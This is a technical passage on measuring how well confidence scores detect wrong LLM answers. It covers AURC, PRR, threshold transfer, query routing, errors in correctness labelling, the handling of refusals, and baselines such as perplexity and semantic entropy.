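The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, as the threshold changes. A common way to compute the area under the curve is to go through the answers from the lowest score upwards and average the precision at each wrong answer. In the worked example, the wrong answers rank first, third and sixth, with precisions of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the area is 0.722. A useless score gives an area roughly equal to the share of wrong answers, which is 0.375 here.

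If each correct answer is replaced with ten correct answers that have the same score, the ROC-AUC is still 0.733, but the precision-recall area drops to 0.419. The area therefore gives a more realistic picture of how well rare errors are detected, but it is harder to compare across datasets with different error rates. It also depends on which class counts as positive. With correct answers as the positive class, the original eight answers have an area of 0.853.

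A detector's score at a fixed threshold can depend mostly on how often the model is wrong. *HalluScan* set thresholds on one subject area, applied them to others, and measured the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The hallucination rate was 93% on its science questions and 2.5% on its commonsense questions. Thresholds from areas with many hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such areas, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would have given 0.05.

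### Rejecting the least certain answers

A system that can decline to answer has to balance coverage, the share of answers it keeps, against risk, the error rate among those answers. Rejecting the two lowest-scored of the eight answers raises accuracy only from 62.5% to 66.7%, because one of the two was correct.

| Answers rejected | Coverage | Risk | Accuracy of the rest | Accuracy with a perfect ranking |
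|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 28.6% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 6 | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve (AURC) as a popular summary of how well a system rejects. For a finite dataset, AURC is the average of the risk column, which is 0.222 here. Random rejection would give 0.375 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 0.103. Since even a perfect ranking doesn't reach zero, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports how far AURC exceeds the perfect ranking's value, which would be 0.119 in this example.

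The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) rescales the same comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) writes it as

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $A$ is the area under the curve of average quality among the kept answers against the share rejected. The software library *LM-Polygraph* (2023) uses an equivalent ratio in its benchmark. For the eight answers the areas are 0.778 for the score, 0.625 for random rejection and 0.897 for a perfect ranking, so the PRR is 0.56. Unlike ROC-AUC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation.

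Published PRR values aren't always comparable. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes PRR over only the first half of the curve, because rejecting more than half of the answers would be impractical in most real systems. With that restriction (zero to four rejections), the PRR in the example falls from 0.56 to 0.41.

### Carrying a threshold to new data

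All of these areas average over many thresholds, while a deployed system has to pick one. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026), operators usually fix a maximum error rate, such as 5%, and want the highest coverage that stays within it. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this coverage for a limit of 20%. In the example, a 20% limit allows 62.5% coverage. If the method rounds its scores to 90 and 80, as in the previous section, the system can keep either every answer, with an error rate of 37.5%, or only the six answers at 90, with an error rate of 33.3%, so neither threshold meets the limit.

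The operator chooses the threshold on labelled data and then applies it to new questions. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 rejects two of the three wrong answers and one of the five right ones. If the next eight questions produce the same scores cut in half, the ROC-AUC is still 0.733, but the same threshold rejects all eight answers.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how often something like this happens. They tested 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and up to 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini. For each target recall from 0 to 1, they found the threshold that flags that share of wrong answers on 500 calibration questions, applied it to 1,000 test questions, and recorded the difference between the target and the recall they got. The average of these differences is the Average Recall Error. The table shows it for some of the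 methods with Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, by the source of the threshold. (Natural Questions is another factual question set.)

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings among sampled answers) | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Attention Score (computed from attention maps) | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
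| INSIDE (hidden states of several answers) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With thresholds from TriviaQA itself, 17 of the 19 methods had an error below 0.05 on Llama-3-8B. On GPT-4o-mini, most errors were between 0.05 and 0.12, so even a threshold from the same dataset isn't fully reliable. Thresholds from GSM8K's mathematics problems gave much larger errors. INSIDE's error of 0.295 means that the share of wrong answers it caught was off by almost 30 percentage points on average. Only semantic entropy, MARS (a weighted average of token log-probabilities) and two related scores called Eccentricity stayed below 0.10 in every test on both models.

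Bakman and colleagues trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on both TriviaQA and GSM8K, yet moving only the threshold from one dataset to the other tripled the error. One limitation of this error measure is that it averages over all recall targets, including ones nobody would choose. It also leaves out precision, which would change with the frequency of incorrect answers even if recall stayed exactly on target.

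Other studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) chose thresholds with a procedure designed to keep the error rate below a limit. With thresholds from Natural Questions, the system accepted no TriviaQA answers, which avoids errors but makes it useless. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds between two datasets of long factual answers, LongFact and FactScore, and the error rates stayed broadly in line with their targets. Those two datasets may be more alike than Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so a threshold probably needs checking on some labelled examples from wherever the system will run.

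### Query routing as a practical test

Query routing uses correctness scores to send each question to whichever of several models seems most likely to get it right. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes this from cascading, where a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer looks poor. A cascade needs a good threshold for switching to the larger model, while a router that chooses before any model has answered needs scores it can compare across models.

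*ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) ran each question through a small "scout" model and trained one probe per candidate model to predict, from the scout's hidden state, whether that candidate would answer correctly. The five candidates had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions covered mathematics, programming, commonsense and general knowledge. Depending on the scout, the probes' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.90.

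Routing accuracy is the share of questions that the chosen model answers correctly. The probes alone reached 63.2%, slightly less than the 65.0% from a rule based on the scout's average log-probability, although the probes were much better calibrated. The full system used the probes for mathematics and programming and the log-probability for everything else, and reached 67.8%. An ideal router that always picks a correct model when there is one would have reached 82.7%.

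This is a modest gain from probes with such high ROC-AUC values. The published percentages all fit a test set of 323 questions, which would make the improvement from 65.0% to 67.8% only nine more correct answers. Bharucha and Pandhare also note that Phi-3 Mini was the best scout for routing (68.4%) even though Qwen2.5-1B had the higher ROC-AUC (0.90 against 0.86). But Phi-3 Mini's lead in routing would be only two questions, far too few to rank the scouts. Their results tables have no row for always using the best single candidate, so it isn't clear that routing was worthwhile at all.

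Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) do include that comparison in *LLM Router*. They also predicted correctness from an open model's hidden states as it read the question, for three pools of candidate models. In a pool of 11 leading models, their router had an average ROC-AUC of 0.86 and beat the best single model by 10.9 percentage points. In a mixed pool of large and small models, it had a higher ROC-AUC, 0.88, but beat the best single model by only 1.2 points.

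This is because routing can help only where the candidates disagree. Among the leading models, at least one was right and another wrong on 62% of the questions, compared with only 35% in the mixed pool. If all candidates got the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, a probe that perfectly separated the easy questions from the hard ones would have a ROC-AUC of 1 for every candidate, but routing would not help.

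The mixed pool also shows why calibration matters here. Two routers that used only the text of the question had almost the same ROC-AUC, 0.807 and 0.802. The one that predicted all the models' success jointly had a Brier score of 0.135 and gained 1.1 points over the best single model. The one with a separate predictor for each model had a Brier score of 0.216 and did 5.9 points worse than the best single model. ROC-AUC checks each predictor's scores only against one another, whereas a router compares scores from different predictors. If one predictor's scores are too high across the board, its model gets questions it shouldn't, and no ROC-AUC will reveal it. (The routers may differ in other ways too, so this is suggestive rather than a clean test.)

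### A larger gain from a lower ROC-AUC

Sinhal and colleagues studied routing images to a person instead of another model. Their simulated system sends the images with the lowest confidence to a specialist and accepts the model's answer on the rest. To measure the gain from routing, they averaged the accuracy on the accepted images over all possible shares sent to the specialist, then subtracted the model's accuracy on all images. Besides the two Gemma models, they tested QuiltNet, which matches an image against written descriptions of each tissue type and uses the probability of the best match as its confidence. The table gives results for 10,004 images and then for 7,180 images from other patients.

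| Model | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Gain from routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuiltNet | 52.7% / 50.3% | 0.672 / 0.684 | +0.148 / +0.165 |
| Gemma-3 | 35.5% / 30.9% | 0.698 / 0.709 | +0.114 / +0.115 |
| MedGemma | 40.6% / 35.2% | 0.499 / 0.528 | −0.004 / +0.037 |

QuiltNet has a lower ROC-AUC than Gemma-3 on both sets and a larger gain on both. This can happen because the two measures weight mistakes differently. In ROC-AUC, every correct-incorrect pair in the wrong order costs the same. In the routing gain, as in AURC and PRR, a confident error is far more expensive, because it stays among the accepted answers until the system has rejected nearly everything else. An error in position $i$ from the top of $N$ answers adds

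$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

to the average risk. With eight answers, an error at the very top adds 0.340 and one at the very bottom adds 0.016.

One ranking can have a higher ROC-AUC than another but lower average accuracy when the lowest-ranked answers are rejected. This happens with two rankings of five correct and three incorrect answers. The first has an incorrect answer at the top, then all five correct ones, then the other two incorrect ones. Its ROC-AUC is 10/15, or 0.667, but its average accuracy over all levels of rejection is 0.611, which is worse than the 0.625 from random rejection. The second has three correct answers at the top, then the three incorrect ones, then the last two correct ones. Its ROC-AUC is only 0.6, but its average accuracy is 0.756.

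QuiltNet's higher overall accuracy doesn't seem to explain its advantage. For a model with accuracy $a$, the largest possible gain is about $-a \ln a$, which is 0.34 for QuiltNet and 0.37 for Gemma-3 on the larger set, so QuiltNet had slightly less room to improve. More likely, QuiltNet made fewer mistakes among its most confident answers. Gemma-3 used only nine different confidence values, and a third of its image pairs were tied. When many images share the top value, the system can't raise its accuracy further by being more selective among them.

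MedGemma's stated confidence was nearly constant, so it gave the system almost no useful information. The small gain on the second set could disappear after accounting for the similarity between images from the same slide. Ranking the images by MedGemma's usual accuracy for the tissue type it predicted, instead of by its stated confidence, worked far better. On the larger set, average accuracy was 0.554, compared with 0.402 using the stated confidence.

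The prompt was partly responsible. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen it for classification performance, without looking at the confidence. With a restructured prompt, on samples of 1,800 images from each set, MedGemma's confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.612 and 0.645 and routing gains of +0.112 and +0.141. The second set is another case where the gain was larger than Gemma-3's although the ROC-AUC was lower. The restructured prompt made MedGemma's confidence useful, but it also gave the lowest accuracy of the five prompts the researchers compared, only about 27%.

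## How answers are marked correct, and how marking errors change the result

ROC-AUC and the other measures above depend on knowing which answers are correct. A program can check multiple-choice answers without mistakes. For free text, researchers use a correctness function, which usually compares the model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset. Correctness functions mark some answers wrongly, and some of these errors make particular confidence scores look better than they are.

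### From a comparison to a label

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. If the reference is "Canberra", it rejects "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A looser version accepts any answer that contains the reference or one of its listed variants. It accepts that sentence, but it would also accept the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra". *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used the looser version on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and creative works.

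ROUGE measures give partial credit for shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual mark is F1, the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. ROUGE-1 and the F1 measure from the SQuAD dataset work similarly but ignore word order.

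Embedding-based functions compare vectors instead of words. SentenceBERT turns each text into one vector and measures the angle between the vectors. BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. These functions can recognise a paraphrase, but they may also mark the wrong city as correct, because different city names can have similar vectors.

AlignScore is a small language model trained to rate how factually consistent one text is with another. A judging model is a general-purpose language model that receives the answer and the reference and marks the answer right or wrong.

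A judging model usually returns a yes or a no. The graded functions need a cut-off, because ROC-AUC requires every answer to be either right or wrong. Santilli and colleagues list four earlier papers that set the cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 at 0.5 and two that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. The choice matters a great deal when references are short. If the reference is a single word and an answer of $L$ words contains it, then

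$$F_1 = \frac{2}{L+1}.$$

With a cut-off of 0.5, a correct answer is marked incorrect if it has more than three words. The limit rises to five words at a cut-off of 0.3 and 19 words at 0.1.

To find out which functions to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected four human marks for each of 450 answers by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows each function's agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

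| Correctness function | Cut-off | Kappa with human markers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Judging model (Qwen2.5-72B) | none | 0.80–0.85 |
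| Another human marker | none | 0.83–0.86 |

AlignScore and the judging model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L F1 at 0.5, the most common cut-off in the earlier papers, scored zero. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so almost every answer was too long to pass.

No single cut-off would have fixed this, because the better cut-off differed between datasets. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L F1 had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47 with a cut-off of 0.1 and below 0.1 with a cut-off of 0.3. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, its kappa was 0.10 to 0.13 with a cut-off of 0.1 and 0.38 to 0.48 with a cut-off of 0.3.

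The human markers were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so if the reference is wrong, the human label is wrong too.

### Errors unrelated to the score

Suppose the correctness function makes mistakes, but among the truly correct answers, and likewise among the truly incorrect ones, the mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers marked incorrect that really are incorrect. ROC-AUC compares an answer marked correct with one marked incorrect. With probability $ab$ both marks are right, and the score orders the pair properly with probability $A$, the true ROC-AUC. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both marks are wrong, and the pair counts as properly ordered with probability $1-A$. In all other cases the two answers are really both correct or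 both incorrect, so the order is a coin toss. Santilli and colleagues add up these cases, and the result simplifies to

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5).$$

In the eight-answer example from the earlier sections, the true ROC-AUC was 0.733. If the correctness function marks one of the five correct answers, chosen at random, as incorrect, then $a$ is 1, $b$ is 3/4, and the formula gives 0.675. Another method scored on the same answers would also lose a quarter of its distance from 0.5. Errors of this kind make every method look worse but, apart from sampling noise, don't change the ranking of methods as long as $a + b$ is above 1.

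Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a similar rule for labels that flip at random with probability $p$. The AUC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by $1-2p$. This matches the formula above when half of the answers are correct.

Marking errors lower ROC-AUC much more when the model makes few mistakes. If a model gives 950 correct and 50 incorrect answers, and the marking function mislabels a random 10% of each, it marks 140 answers incorrect, 95 of which are really correct. A true ROC-AUC of 0.75 would then come out at about 0.58, compared with 0.70 if there were equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A low ROC-AUC on an accurate model may therefore partly reflect marking errors.

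### Errors that share a cause with the score

The 0.675 in the example is an average over the five correct answers that the function could have failed. If it fails the one with the highest score, the measured ROC-AUC is 0.5. If it fails the one with the lowest score, the ROC-AUC is 0.875, well above the true value, because that low score now counts as a successful prediction. When a function tends to fail correct answers with low scores, the scoring method will look better than it is. Methods that don't give lower scores to the answers the function fails get no such boost, so the ranking of methods can change.

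Answer length can inflate ROC-AUC by affecting both the confidence score and the marking. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, each below 1, so it falls as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.73 and a 12-token answer has 0.28. ROUGE F1 also penalises long answers, because words that aren't in the reference answer lower its precision. A correct answer in a long sentence is therefore likely to get a low confidence score and be marked incorrect, and ROC-AUC counts this as a success for the score.

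Santilli and colleagues tested how much the marking method matters by changing only the correctness function. They compared seven functions, some with several cut-offs, on four question datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral). The eight scoring methods included sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes. Perplexity uses the average log-probability per token, so extra tokens don't automatically make an answer look less certain.

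Changing the correctness function changed the ranking of the methods as well as their ROC-AUC values. Santilli and colleagues report rank correlations that explain why. When higher scores mean more confidence, sequence probability had a correlation of −0.9 with answer length, and the labels from ROUGE-L F1 (cut-off 0.1) had a correlation of −0.7 with length. Labels from the judging model had no correlation with length. Sequence probability therefore had a correlation of 0.7 with the ROUGE labels but only 0.1 with the judge's. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.0 with the ROUGE labels and 0.2 with the judge's. Sequence probability therefore appears far better than perplexity under ROUGE, but slightly worse under the judge.

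The clearest sign of a problem with marking came from two baselines that used only the length of the answer, in tokens or characters. They competed with the real methods when word-overlap and embedding functions marked the answers, but ranked last when AlignScore and the judging model did. Length bias can also enter through training, since a probe trained on ROUGE labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may explain the high rank of sequence probability in the 2023 LM-Polygraph benchmark.

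The strength of the effect probably depends on the prompt. Researchers developed overlap measures for systems trained to answer in the style of the references, so asking for whole sentences when the references are short is close to the worst case. Adding a few examples of short answers to the prompt should reduce the mismatch, though Santilli and colleagues don't think it removes the underlying problem.

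ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because it doesn't depend on the number of words in the answer. But it rewards a model for listing several candidate answers, one of which is right. Rare words may also cause marking errors by reducing the overlap with the reference. They may lower the model's confidence too, so a correct but unusually worded answer would get both a low confidence score and a wrong label.

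### How much the choice of function can change a ranking

Ielanskyi and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. Of the 14 evaluations they list, five used ROUGE, five used a judging model and only two used human marks. On common question datasets, ROUGE and BLEU (a similar overlap measure from machine translation) disagreed substantially with each other and with judging models. On two of the datasets, CoQA and SQuAD, the overlap measures and judging models also ranked the scoring methods differently.

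They then measured how far a researcher could exploit this. As a reference they averaged results over several judges, and recorded how often each of 14 methods came in the top three. They compared this with the correctness function most favourable to each method. These are some of the results:

| Method | Top three with averaged judges | Top three with the most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
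| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33% |
| Sequence probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 69% |
| P(True) | 25% | 37.5% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained from a favourable choice of marking function. These gains are upper limits, since they assume someone tries every function and keeps the best. But when a paper reports one function without giving a reason, readers can't rule out that it was chosen this way.

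In the last row, answer length was among the top three in 31% of the tests even with averaged judges, whereas it came last under judging models in the study by Santilli and colleagues. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that a model that doesn't know the answer may ramble, so length may carry some real information about correctness. Asking for one brief sentence would leave less room for rambling. A good result for a length-sensitive score therefore isn't necessarily an artefact, but it should be compared with the result for length alone.

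The simplest remedy Ielanskyi and colleagues propose is to use more than one judge. A judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the model, or a rerun. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's ROC-AUC reached 0.04. Four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. They propose computing a separate ROC-AUC from each judge's marks and averaging the results. This makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove the pull towards 0.5, because that pull affects each of the averaged values. A majority vote on each answer could reduce it if the judges' mistakes were independent.

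A more thorough remedy is to choose tasks that a program can check exactly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests or text that must satisfy stated constraints, though the results may not carry over to factual questions. On the constrained-text task, comparing an answer with the reference is misleading, because two texts can both meet the constraints and have nothing else in common. Only the largest judging models, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the scoring methods in a way that correlated with the exact check.

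Two other tests don't require marking answers. One checks whether a model is less confident on questions that have no answer or only a disputed one. The other shuffles some of the words in a passage and checks whether confidence falls as the shuffling increases. Both avoid marking errors, but they measure how a model responds to bad input, not how well its right answers can be separated from its wrong ones.

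Ielanskyi and colleagues summarise results across many tests with Elo ratings, which come from chess. They treat each combination of model and dataset as a game between methods, won by the one with the better result. A method rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. Using these ratings makes it harder to select only favourable results, but a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1.

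### When the judge is related to the model

Averaging over judges can't remove a mistake that all of them make. This is most worrying when a judge also helps produce the confidence score. If the same language model marks the answers and, for example, rates how plausible they are, it may mistake the same false answers for correct ones both times. Santilli and colleagues warn that this would inflate the method's ROC-AUC, though they expect the effect to be limited because judges make few mistakes.

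But even a few marking errors can matter. Suppose 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers have scores that are unrelated to correctness, and the judge wrongly accepts the 25 incorrect answers with the highest scores. The measured ROC-AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.55, although 97.5% of the labels are right. This is an extreme case, because every error falls where it raises the ROC-AUC most, but many papers report differences between methods of about 0.05 or less.

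The judge can also be related to the model it marks without being the same model. Santilli and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to mark answers from four models, including the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Their human check covered only answers from Qwen2.5-7B, so it shows that the judge was accurate on its own family's answers but not whether it marked Falcon's or Mistral's differently. They also raise the possibility that a judge's marks and a model's stated confidence both depend on vocabulary or writing style, which would be harder to detect than a shared dependence on length. They recommend checking any judge against human marks before using it on a new task. To detect bias towards the judge's own family, that check would have to include answers from several model families.

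### Refusals and "I don't know"

A reply of "I don't know" is neither a correct answer nor a false claim. Researchers can count such replies as wrong, leave them out, or treat them as a separate class. This choice can change the ROC-AUC more than switching scoring methods does.

Suppose the model in the eight-answer example also refuses four other questions. Leaving the refusals out keeps the ROC-AUC at 0.733. If they count as wrong and the method scores them below all eight answers, the ROC-AUC rises to 31/35, or 0.886. If the method scores them above all eight, it falls to 11/35, or 0.314. This last case is realistic when the scores are token probabilities, because a model can assign very high probability to the words "I don't know".

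Sadeghi and Becker ran an experiment in which most replies were refusals. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B 4,000 PopQA questions, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". The models declined 57% to 78% of the questions and answered 11% to 21% correctly. Each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers per question. A linear probe then read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether at least one of the six answers was correct. The baseline was the entropy of the first answer token,

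$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible first tokens.

The size of the probe's advantage depended on which questions the comparison included:

| Questions included | What the score has to separate | Probe's lead in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer wrong | A correct answer among the five samples, or none | Llama +0.13, Gemma +0.17, Qwen no lead |
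| Greedy answer wrong or a refusal | The same | +0.09 to +0.37 |
| All questions | A correct answer among all six, or none | Llama +0.15, Gemma +0.11, Qwen no lead |

The lead of up to 0.37 seems to come mostly from entropy failing on refusals, probably for the reason given above, so it is not evidence that the probe detects wrong answers much better than entropy does. The comparison covers only questions that the model's greedy answer did not get right. It separates those the model could have answered correctly in another attempt from those it could not, and refusals dominate the second group. Across all questions, refusals made up 82% of the cases without a correct answer for Llama, 92% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma, and the probe had trained on this mixture. Once refusals were included, entropy was close to chance or below it for Llama and Gemma.

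Without refusals, the evidence for the probe is much weaker. Only 71 of Llama's wrong answers, 33 of Qwen's and 35 of Gemma's had a correct sample, and ROC-AUC was low, at 0.61 to 0.64. Entropy also did better than the probe at separating wrong answers that the model repeated in at least four of the five samples from those it repeated in at most two.

The labels in this experiment also contain errors. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$ in each sample, all five samples are wrong with probability $(1-q)^5$, which is 0.44 when $q$ is 0.15. The experiment therefore labels many questions that the model can sometimes answer as having no correct answer.

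Sadeghi and Becker identified refusals using a list of phrases such as "not sure" and "no idea". Their program checks for these phrases before it looks for the right answer, so it would count "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" as a refusal.

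## Scores taken from the output: token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

Several scores need neither open weights nor a trained probe, so they are the natural baselines for internal signals. The table lists what each one requires. Compute is roughly the number of times the model runs, with one ordinary answer as 1×. The figures for the last three rows come from *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

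| Score | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Probability of each chosen token | 1× |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives at each token | 1× |
| Agreement among ten extra answers | Text only | 11× |
| Semantic entropy with ten extra answers | Text and a model that compares meanings | 11× |
| P(True) | Probability of one token in a second prompt | 2× |
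| Stated confidence | Text only | 1× |

### Sequence probability and perplexity

Perplexity corrects for the tendency of sequence probability to fall with length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. For an answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$,

$$\text{average log-probability} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln p_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\text{average log-probability}}.$$

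A low perplexity means high confidence.

Suppose a model names the capitals of four countries, and each word is one token. For "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", the token probabilities are 0.8, 0.9, 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.8. Their product is 0.536, the average log probability is −0.104 and the perplexity is 1.11. "The capital of Morocco is Casablanca" has the same token probabilities except for the last word, which has a probability of 0.3.

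| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | 0.600 | 1.67 |
| Istanbul | no | 0.550 | 1.82 |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | yes | 0.536 | 1.11 |
| The capital of Morocco is Casablanca | no | 0.201 | 1.31 |

Sequence probability ranks "Istanbul" above the Ottawa sentence, although the model gave the name "Ottawa" a much higher probability than "Istanbul". Perplexity orders that pair correctly but ranks the Casablanca sentence above "Canberra", because it averages the low probability of "Casablanca" with the high probabilities of five other words. Each score gets three of the four correct-incorrect pairs right, so both have a ROC-AUC of 0.75, even though they get different pairs wrong.

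In real data, the ROC-AUCs of sequence probability and perplexity can be much further apart. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports a task on which, for Llama-2-13B-Chat, sequence probability had a ROC-AUC of 0.76 and perplexity had 0.25. On another task both had 0.59, as would happen if every answer were one token long.

Summed and average log-probability also perform very differently on long solutions to mathematics problems. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH, a set of competition problems. The summed log-probability, which ranks answers as sequence probability does, had a ROC-AUC of 0.907. The average had 0.413, so correct solutions tended to have slightly less probable tokens than incorrect ones. The sum probably did well because it becomes more negative with length and the model writes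 more on problems it fails. The experiment also capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and a solution that hits the cap before reaching its final answer is long and wrong. A score based on length alone might do nearly as well here, and a probe that beats perplexity on such data may have learned little more than length.

### Token entropy

Log-probability uses only the token the model chose. Token entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the alternatives. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If 50 alternatives have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65, though the log-probability is the same. Researchers usually average the entropy over the answer's tokens, but can also take the sum or the maximum.

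Commercial interfaces typically return at most the 20 most probable tokens, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro left out the rest. Omitting them would lower the entropy from 2.65 to 1.22 in the case with 50 rival tokens. The approximation is therefore least accurate when the model is most uncertain.

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, average token entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.774 and the sum of the token entropies reached 0.914, while average log-probability was below chance. No single summary of the entropies was best in every case. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the 10th percentile did best on MATH (0.825) and the sum did best on GSM8K (0.765). Picking the best of eleven summaries on the test data would overstate this baseline's performance.

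All of these scores measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer may still split it between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the log-probability of the first token and raises the entropy.

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times with random sampling and see whether the answers agree. The simplest score is the share of samples that match the answer under test. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a version for free text that works in three steps:

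1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, $-\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$.

In the full version, $P(c)$ is the sum of the sequence probabilities of the answers in group $c$, rescaled so that the values for all groups sum to 1. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the generated text, and it performed about as well.

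Suppose six of ten samples mean Canberra, in three different wordings used three, two and one times. Three samples mean Sydney, in two wordings used twice and once, and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.90.$$

Treating each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 1.70. If all ten samples meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be 0 regardless of their wording.

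Semantic entropy had an average ROC-AUC of 0.790 across five datasets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). However, the grouping can be wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 gave the year in some samples and the full date in others. The grouping treated these as different answers, so the entropy was high even though the samples did not conflict.

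Semantic entropy is calculated for a question as a whole, so every answer to the same question gets the same score. It can help identify risky questions but can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so its within-question ROC-AUC is always 0.5. The share of samples that match a particular answer can differ between answers to the same question, so it can be used to compare them.

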